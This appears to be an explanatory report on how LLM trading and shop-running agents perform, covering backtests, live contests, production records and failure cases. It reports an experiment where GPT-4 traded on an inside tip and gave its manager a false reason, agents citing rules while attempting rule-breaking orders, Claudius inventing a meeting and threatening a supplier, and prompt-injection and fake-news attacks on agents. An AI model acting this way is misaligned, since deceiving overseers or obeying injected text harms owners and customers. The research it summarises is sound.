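Holding few shares in 2022 might make the agents look skilled. On an average day that year they had only 44% of their money in shares, so they had less to lose, and all six models lost less than the S&P 500 fund. The agents' timing was poor in 2020, when they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

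None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of trading estimates alpha with a standard error of about 7 points, so an alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be significant. The average over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also added up the absolute sizes of the parts of each return, and market and style exposure made up 78% of the total in the median run.

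The individual trades showed no skill either. Wang compared each of the 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. About as many runs landed in the bottom 5% as in the top 5%. The shares the agents sold then beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

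The five models that traded regularly favoured shares with good news, but the news did not improve their returns. Wang repeated the blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines, and their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Giving each share another company's headlines made no measurable difference either. Memory did not help much either. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall 2022 well, but its forecasts for that year were no better when the prompt included the real company names.

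### What the agents did well

The agents were better at carrying out rules than at choosing shares. In a smaller test with nine shares and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of the account in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or weak. This lowered the percentage held in shares in all six comparisons, by 30.3 points on average, and made the largest drawdown 9.4 points smaller, but it did not measurably change the return. The effect of a simpler rule, to keep half the account in cash at all times, depended on the market. It raised the return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020.

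Wang's agents also did not borrow when they could. In another test, three models had accounts that allowed them to invest up to twice their own money, and on average they invested 47% of it.

### Where skill could still exist

Wang tested small and mid-size models that made one decision a week, without tools or long-term memory, about some of the most closely watched companies in the world. A stronger model might do better, and so might an agent that trades shares in smaller companies, whose prices take longer to reflect news. Wang cites Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT's ratings of headlines from after its training cutoff predicted later price moves, especially for small companies.

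*Profit Mirage* also reports some results in the agents' favour. It describes returns that collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff, but two systems beat buying and holding on all six assets in a later test from July 2024 to June 2025. One was TradingAgents, which was among the five agents whose Sharpe ratio fell. The other was the researchers' own system, which has the model write a trading program instead of choosing each trade. It earned 165% on Tesla shares, compared with 58% for holding them. These results are only weak evidence of skill, because the six assets were famous names such as Nvidia and Bitcoin, the test covered one year, and the researchers did not calculate alpha.

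Faster trading might also help, but the time to act is short. For the ten companies with the most earnings news in 2026, Wang found that shares moved 0.40% in the direction of an earnings or outlook headline within about an hour. An agent that traded after that hour earned no measurable return. Wang suggests that builders supply an advantage themselves, such as private data or a signal they have already tested, and use the model to carry out the strategy. The benchmark did not include such an agent.

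## What happened when trading agents entered live markets?

Live trading removes two problems with backtests, because an agent can't read future news or remember future prices. Luck and market exposure still affect the results, and an agent that trades real money can lose it.

### Six models with $10,000 each

The best-known live test, Alpha Arena, ran its first season from 18 October to 3 November 2025. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by Nof1, the startup that ran the test, describes the set-up. Six models each received $10,000 of real money and traded without human intervention on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date whose value follows the price of a cryptocurrency. Traders can use them to bet on a rise (going long) or a fall (going short), usually with leverage. Every two to three minutes,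 each model received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, along with a list of its own positions, and replied with an order or a decision to hold. The models received no news, and their goal was to make as much money as possible.

Accounts of the final balances differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives figures shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports different losses for four of the models.

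| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from Protos' profits and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |
| Total | $42,298 | $43,171 |

Nof1 published its own report before the season ended, so the report can't show which of the two counts is right. By either count, the models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000 in 17 days, and only Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek made money.

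The agents could lose so much so quickly because they traded with leverage. On 19 October, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, and Claude put up a twentieth of that, about $3,350, as a deposit. Every 1% fall in bitcoin would have cost $670, or 20% of the deposit. If bitcoin had fallen just 3.8%, to $103,972, the exchange would have closed the position by force, and Claude would have lost about $2,500, three quarters of the deposit and a quarter of its whole account. Claude had also set a price at which to sell before that point, which should have limited the loss to about $1,000. Bitcoin rose 2.8% instead, and the position closed after 16 hours with a gain of about $1,800.

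### Same instructions, different habits

The six models received the same instructions and data but traded very differently. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went short much more often than the others, while Claude almost never did. Qwen3 Max took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. It also reported the highest confidence in its trades, although Nof1 found no apparent link between confidence and results. Grok 4 held its positions longest in trial runs. Over the season Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, according to Protos, and only 25% to 30% of each model's trades made money. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees, about 40% of its profit before fees.

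Small changes to the prompt also changed how the models traded. When an early prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order. Some models hesitated when the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing. In early runs the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their gains. Nof1 responded by asking for exit plans and fewer, larger positions, and by introducing leverage. The final balances therefore show how six models performed with one particular prompt, and another prompt could have produced a different ranking.

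Halfway through the season, on 27 October, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had roughly doubled their money, but a week later the market had turned and most of the gains had gone. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had by 27 October. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

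### Eight models trade shares

A second round, season 1.5, began on 19 November 2025, according to a betting page on Struct. It moved from cryptocurrencies to shares in American technology companies. The student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists eight entrants: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Max. Each model traded in four two-week contests, with $10,000 for each. Depending on the contest, the models had to trade on a variety of signals, act defensively, react to their rivals' results, or use high leverage.

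Changing the market and the instructions did not help much. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, think for longer, use more data and take several steps before each decision.

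Other public contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them. At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model made money in only two, so news about a winning model is a poor guide to what a typical agent earns. Public contests could understate what agents can do, though. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone with a profitable agent would keep it secret. But he also says that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting advantage.

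### Live prices and simulated money

Other tests use live prices but simulated portfolios, which makes it cheaper to include many models. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, over 50 trading days from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 American stocks and cash, and another of contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession.

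All 21 models made money on shares, with gains from 1.8% to 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 gained the most on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Scores on LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes for chatbot answers, had almost no correlation with share returns (0.05). The published results include no buy-and-hold portfolio for comparison, so market exposure could explain all of the gains on shares.

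Yu and colleagues tested whether the models were only guessing by replacing each day's portfolio with one from several days earlier. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%, which suggests that the models responded to current information, even though most of them lost money. On shares, a two-day delay slightly improved returns.

### Why can't a few weeks rank the models?

On shares, the best and worst of these 21 models finished 4.5 percentage points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce. Their portfolios had a yearly standard deviation of about 10.5%. A year has about 252 trading days, so over 50 days this comes to

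10.5% × √(50/252) = 4.7%

Much of this variation affects all the models alike, because they choose from the same shares. If each pair of portfolios has a correlation of 0.9, the variation specific to each model has a standard deviation of 4.7 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 1.5 points. Among 21 equally skilled models, the best would then typically finish 5 to 6 points ahead of the worst.

A longer test reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so it takes about 16 years to distinguish a ratio of 0.5 from zero with 95% confidence. Most models are out of date long before then. A new model also can't trade on the days used for the existing ranking, as Wang points out.

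The choice of market also affects how well a model appears to trade. Claude rarely went short in Alpha Arena, and a model with that habit will tend to look skilled when prices rise and careless when they fall.

Models' rankings by return can change within a month. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 by having them trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The researchers ran several versions of each agent and tracked how the models ranked by total return. Pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times, depending on the version. Rankings of how well the models used tools, memory and rules were much steadier, with at most eight swaps.

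### Does the program matter more than the model?

The program around a model controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which orders it can place. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the program's effect from the model's with a test called Agent Market Arena. They combined four agent programs with five models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In August and September 2025, each of the 20 combinations made one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, using simulated portfolios.

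Qian and colleagues concluded that the program affected returns more than the model did. But one program, HedgeFundAgent, had the same returns to two decimal places with all five models. Either the model didn't influence its decisions or something went wrong in the test. Without that program, switching models changed the results about as much as switching programs. On Tesla shares, the gap between the best and worst result averaged 40 points across models and 42 across programs. On shares in the drug company BioMarin, it was 16 points across models and 11 across programs. Comparing five models with only three programs slightly widens the gap across models, but even allowing for that, the results only weakly support the conclusion.

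The paper also states that agents consistently beat buying and holding, which its own results contradict.

| Asset | Return from buying and holding | Combinations that beat it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | 5, all HedgeFundAgent |

LiveMACE shows in more detail what a program can add. Zhao and colleagues started with a basic agent and built versions with more tools, a memory that lasted between decisions, a list of trading rules, or a team of specialised agents.

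Memory reduced the worst losses for all five models, but its effect on total return ranged from a gain of 2.9 points for Grok to a loss of 6.5 points for Qwen. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson, while Gemini stored 93 lessons and made the poorest use of them. Using a team of agents raised returns for three of the four models tested this way, but all four had larger drawdowns.

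How well the models followed rules matters most to customers who rely on instructions to limit risk. Pass rates on strict rules, such as a cap on one asset's share of the portfolio, ranged from 61% for Qwen to 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek both earned about 5.7%, so a customer who looked only at returns would not have noticed that GPT-5.4 passed 68% of the time and DeepSeek 88%. Many violations were arithmetic errors in which a model failed to add a new order correctly to its existing holdings. Agents in Wang's backtest reliably followed a simple rule about cash, so the difficulty probably depends on how much the model has to calculate.

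### Thousands of agents with their users' money

The largest record of agents trading their users' money comes from a company that ran them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with ether, the Ethereum network's currency. For 21 days in February and March 2026, agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly to speculate. Users could write a strategy and adjust five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades.

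The median account kept 49% of its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. But in total, users withdrew 92% as much ether as they had deposited. This could be because larger accounts lost much less, or because their owners left more of the money uninvested. Trading in this market was also unusually expensive. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling with the whole account 15 times would have halved it even if prices had never moved.

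In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), users who gave specific instructions, by naming exit conditions or changing particular settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Users chose their own instructions, though, so those who wrote specific ones may simply have known more about trading.

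The same company later ran a second group of agents, which traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Over one week in August, 15% of the active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may have over-represented better traders, but the simulation favoured the agents because it left out some of the costs of real trading. By late July the agents had lost $217,000 in total, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

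These records give better evidence than Agent Market Arena that the program matters. Median leverage was five times in calm and volatile markets alike, although prices moved almost six times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Users had largely set it in advance with the risk slider. The program also showed agents a list of the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most, and agents bought the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Automatic orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but none of the exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested made the agents profitable.

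A stronger model might not have changed much. In June, the company replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 gave more consistent answers but cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the Qwen models. The situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

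None of these agents traded ordinary shares in a customer's brokerage account. Robinhood's figures for its agent accounts cover their number, assets and tool use but not their returns. Results are also hard to check for crypto agents that trade from users' own wallets, because the money is spread over many private accounts, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). But a broker records every deposit and order in its agent accounts, so it could calculate and publish the median return.

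## What goes wrong when a model can place orders and move money?

On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holding of that currency, which the agent valued at about $250,000. Its builder, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had launched it days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The loss did not come from a change in prices, and Pash found no sign of an attack.

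### How did a $300 tip become 52 million tokens?

Soon after the launch, strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR in the agent's name and gave its wallet about 5% of the supply, some 52 million tokens. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth more and sending them to people who begged for money on X. Pash explains what happened next in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

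1. The agent's conversation came to include a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request, and the agent stopped.
2. Before the software shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the model to save important facts to files. The crash bypassed this step.
3. Pash started a new session. The files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens.
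4. The agent read its old conversations and picked up the habit of tipping, but not the size of its holding.
5. A man asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to treat his uncle's tetanus. That was about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them.

At that day's price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the transfer was nearly 1,500 times too large. A program that capped every tip at $1,000 would have stopped it.

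Pash says the agent understood the request but misinterpreted its own balance. If so, a clearer instruction would not have helped. Finder instead describes the error as a misread instruction. Others suspected a misplaced decimal point, and ChainCatcher reports a version in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,283. Pash's explanation fits better than a decimal error, because 52,439 tokens were worth about $440, not $320, and a decimal error would have matched the agent's whole balance only by coincidence. However, his explanation rests largely on his word.

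The value of the gift is also uncertain. Pash puts it at about $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000. Such figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but selling 5% of a small coin's supply pushes the price down. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of their quoted value. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says he sold only some of them for that amount. A quick sale of all the tokens would therefore have raised at least $40,000, and a slower one might have raised more because publicity later lifted the price.

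The agent had received nearly all of these tokens free. Trading in LOBSTAR also earned it fees, and by the end of the day its wallet held more than $300,000.

### Instructions that produce the wrong trades

Other agents have failed at different stages of a decision, from reading the instruction to explaining the trade. Most of the measurements come from simulations.

Some misreadings happen without interference. In Alpha Arena's early tests, models read price lists backwards. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reversed the meaning of parts of the prompt to measure how much a faulty instruction can change an agent's trading. The simulation replayed October 2025 with about 100 Nasdaq companies, $5,000 per agent and no trading costs.

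When given misleading instructions, an agent that chose its own tools made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in a single asset. Its return for the month fell from 7.81% to 0.89%, and real trading costs would have reduced it further. The return of an agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps fell from 0.91% to 0.57%. Few customers would write instructions this misleading, so the results don't show the effect of a typical instruction.

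### False news and altered headlines

In May 2026, an attacker's message caused a crypto wallet linked to the chatbot Grok to send tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The source is the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents.

Laboratory tests show that smaller changes can also matter. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) simulated 14 months of trading in ten large American companies. A language model rated each headline as good or bad news, and another program combined the ratings with price forecasts to choose the trades. In each run, the researchers altered the headlines about one company on a single day, in ways a human reader would not notice.

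When nobody altered the news, the system earned 19.22% over the 14 months using FinBERT, a small model built to rate financial news. One kind of alteration lowered this by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 points in the worst case. Altering the news on one day can have such a large effect because a changed order leaves the system with a different portfolio, which affects later trades. In one run, the altered headlines instead raised the return by 4.58 points.

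Larger general-purpose models were less vulnerable to the same alteration. The average changes in the table count gains and losses alike.

| Model rating the headlines | Return with unaltered news | Average change in return | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 points | 17.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 3.8 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 points | 10.0 points |
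| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

OpenAI's o3 often recognised the altered text and corrected for it. With FinBERT, the system stayed profitable on average despite the alterations, so an owner who looked only at returns could easily have missed the problem.

False news can also change many of an agent's decisions without reducing its return much. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 60 days of bitcoin trading from spring 2023. Fake items made up 69% of the news that the agent retrieved. (Ren and colleagues instead describe the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision.) On 16 of the 60 days (26.7%), the agent made a different decision than in its run with genuine news, but its return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%.

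Three other methods of writing fake news changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and the agent's return rose to between 40% and 53%. Over 60 days of bitcoin prices, luck can easily outweigh the harm from bad information, so the number of changed decisions is better evidence of the weakness than the change in return. Some decisions, though, might have differed between two runs with the same news.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated stories misled a trading agent 62% of the time on average, across 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 shares. The stories had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text can't reliably tell them apart. The paper recommends verifying a story's source and limiting the size of the trades it can trigger.

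Analysts' opinions can mislead a model in a similar way. Hu and Zhao's *Fin-Bias* (2026), which Ren and colleagues review, found that models largely copied the analyst rating in a company report, even when the rating was fake.

### Wrong records of what the agent owns

An agent needs to know what it holds to decide what to buy or sell. In one *TradeTrap* test, an agent that had received false prices sold all its shares. The next day it listed nine Apple shares, worth $2,336, that it no longer owned, and it made no trades.

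Yan and colleagues also gave agents false information about their holdings while keeping the true records separately. One agent saw the same positive holding however much it sold, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed short selling, these sales became a growing bet against the asset in a rising market. The agent lost 61% of its money in a month.

Another agent always saw a holding of zero and kept buying. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the asset was gaining value, but at one point 63% of its portfolio was in a single asset.

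False entries can also do lasting damage when an agent saves them and rereads them in later sessions. In a separate test, fabricated trades in an agent's position files cut its return from 7.81% to 1.88%.

An agent connected to a broker can request its true holdings before each order. That check would catch many of these errors, though it may not be enough. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the agent's balance was correct, but it also needed the balance from before the purchase to work out how many tokens it had just bought.

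Ren and colleagues found no study that put errors into an agent's records and then compared those records with a broker's or a blockchain's. The simulations therefore show how much harm a wrong record can do, but not how reliably such a comparison would prevent it.

### The same inputs, a different order

Even with correct instructions, data and memory, an agent may make different decisions when given the same inputs again. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) ran agents more than 4,700 times on three kinds of financial task. Ren and colleagues report that the leading models gave repeatable results on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust an agent.

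Small variations between runs add up. Suppose an agent makes one decision each trading day, and each decision independently has a 96% chance of being the same in a second run. The chance that all 21 decisions in a month match is 0.96²¹, or about 42%. Two customers with the same agent, instructions and starting balance could therefore own different portfolios within a month.

Providers can also update a model without telling its users. A customer who tests an agent in March may have a different model trading in April, even though the app's settings look the same.

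### Orders that nobody authorised

A model can make a sensible decision and still place a bad order, and rules in its prompt don't always prevent this, as *LiveMACE* showed. Rules work better when an ordinary program enforces them. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), a laboratory study that Ren and colleagues describe, tested this with 36 attempts to get an unauthorised action accepted. An agent without controls accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When the agent could only propose an action and a separate program checked permissions and approvals, the system accepted none.

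The program also allowed all eight legitimate actions in the test. This matters because a system that blocks everything would be safe but useless to customers who want to trade. Eight cases are too few, though, to show that the program rarely blocks legitimate actions. If the cases are independent, a program that wrongly blocks 30% of legitimate actions would still allow all eight about 6% of the time.

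Another language model acting as a risk manager is a weaker safeguard if an attacker can manipulate it too. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of trading agents. Ren and colleagues report that attacks on the risk manager reversed its decision on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days when an attack was possible. But the median successful attack lost no money, so an owner who investigates only after a loss would miss many attacks.

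### Can an agent explain its own trade?

A customer who doesn't understand a trade will probably ask the agent for its reasons, and the answer may sound plausible but be wrong. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked models which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks, such as sorting cases from tables of data. According to Ren and colleagues, the models' explanations did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

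Lobstar Wilde's public account of its mistake was also inaccurate. According to SolanaFloor, the agent wrote that it had tried to send the man $4, apparently confusing SOL with dollars. He had asked for 4 SOL, and the agent had bought about $300 of tokens for him. Reconstructing a trade therefore requires records that the agent can't rewrite, covering the data, the order and any approval.

A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. *KalshiBench* (Nel, 2025) tested leading models on prediction-market questions whose answers became known only after the models' training cutoffs, and every model was overconfident. Overconfidence could be costly if an agent uses its confidence to decide how much to invest, but Ren and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested whether it leads to losses.

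### An inside tip and a false report

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether a model under pressure to perform would break the law and conceal it. They had GPT-4 act as a trading agent in a simulated company and gave it an inside tip, which is important information about a company that the public doesn't have. Trading on such a tip is illegal.

Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trades to nearly zero.

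The experiment involved no real money or company, and the researchers designed the situation to make misconduct more likely. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could behave this way, but not how often an agent would do so in an ordinary brokerage account. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its rate of misconduct is a poor estimate of the rate for models customers use now.

A newer study, *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of rules. It recorded separately what simulated agents said, which orders they attempted, and whether the trading system blocked those orders. Agents could cite the rules and sound compliant while attempting orders that broke them. Ren and colleagues conclude that instructions in a prompt cannot replace checks when the order goes through. *ReguSim* measured whether orders followed the rules, not whether a newer model would lie about an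 inside tip.

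## What happens when a model gives the orders and people carry them out?

A trading agent can place its own orders, but an agent that runs a shop needs people to do physical work such as unpacking boxes. In a few experiments since 2023, a model has decided how to use a sum of money and people have carried out its decisions. People also influenced the results in all of these experiments, sometimes more than the model did.

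### Following GPT-4's business plan

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and that he would be its link to the physical world. Fortune (2023) reported that the model had $100 and that its only goal was to turn that into as much money as it could. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, Fall ruled out illegal schemes and manual labour and promised daily updates for 30 days.

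GPT-4 proposed a website, Green Gadget Guru, that would earn commission by recommending sustainable products. It suggested a logo, which Fall touched up himself, and put $40 of the remaining $62.84 into Facebook and Instagram ads. By the end of the first day the venture had more than $1,300, mostly from investors and people who bought advertising space on Fall's Twitter account, The Decoder's *HustleGPT* reports. Investments and donations reached as much as $7,700 within four days. By 22 March, revenue was $130, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed*.

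The venture raised about $59 from supporters for every dollar it earned. Fall had fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers before the experiment and more than 96,000 a few days into it. The money shows that people enjoyed watching a man obey GPT-4, but it is very weak evidence that GPT-4 had found a good business. Someone who followed the same plan in private would not have had these backers.

Fall went quiet about the project in May, and the website later went offline. He had handed every decision to the AI, but he told the finance company Mercury that "the real magic happens in the middle", where people go back and forth with it.

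### A teenager trades for ChatGPT

In 2025 Nathan Smith, who turned 17 during the experiment, let ChatGPT manage a portfolio of micro-caps, the shares of very small companies, for six months. He described the set-up in *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* (2025), published on HackerNoon under the name nathanbsmith729. After each trading day he gave the model the closing data, and it had full control over what the account held. Once a week it could use Deep Research, a mode for longer web searches, to rethink the whole portfolio.

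Smith's own choices still shaped the results. He picked the type of share and the six-month deadline. He had also planned to test DeepSeek, but dropped it after it lost about 20% in the first week. Leaving out a losing model makes AI look better, just as publishing only the best of many backtests does. In August Smith admitted that his methods had been "pretty sloppy and untrustworthy" and promised to change them.

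With about seven weeks to go, the portfolio consisted of three healthcare companies. One was waiting for an American regulator's decision on its drug and another for the results of a clinical trial. According to the plan published by HackerNoon, one success might be enough to match the S&P 500, and two could triple the portfolio's value. To prevent catastrophic losses, the plan relied on stop-losses, which are orders to sell once a price falls to a set level. They give little protection against a failed trial, because the share price can halve between one trade and the next, and the order then sells at the lower price. The deadline made long shots attractive, since an account that is behind has little time to catch up.

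The portfolio then gained 21.5% in one week in November. It had another good week, but at Thanksgiving it was still 11% below its starting value, so it must have been down by more than a quarter before the two gains. The experiment ended around Christmas. When a portfolio can move by a fifth in a week, six months of results can't show whether ChatGPT has any skill.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

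Running a business gives a model many more ways to lose money. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The companies told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge.

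Claudius lost money, mostly through poor pricing:

- It turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. Buying these cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out.
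- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. It later announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days.

For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic's staff objected, it tried to send several emails to the company's security team. It returned to normal after it recorded in its notes a meeting with that team that never took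 place.

Anthropic could not say what triggered this. The set-up had partly misled Claudius, since its email tool sent no real emails and Andon Labs was secretly posing as the wholesalers. The claim about the blazer was harmless, but inventing Sarah could have caused problems in an ordinary company. A manager that invents an agreement may blame a worker for breaking it, or cancel a supplier's contract over it.

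### Which fixes worked?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

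Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Its quotes became higher, and its delivery estimates became longer but more realistic. It is hard to measure how much each change helped, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. It also made arithmetic errors. In one message it gave revenue as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so Cash tended to share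 Claudius's weaknesses.

People kept finding ways to get bad decisions out of the agents. One employee proposed fixing the price of January's onions in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who were testing their own machine, talked the agent into giving away its whole stock.

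### Luna's shop and Mona's café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. To buy something, customers pick up a telephone and talk to Luna.

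Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to decorate the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask who could come in.

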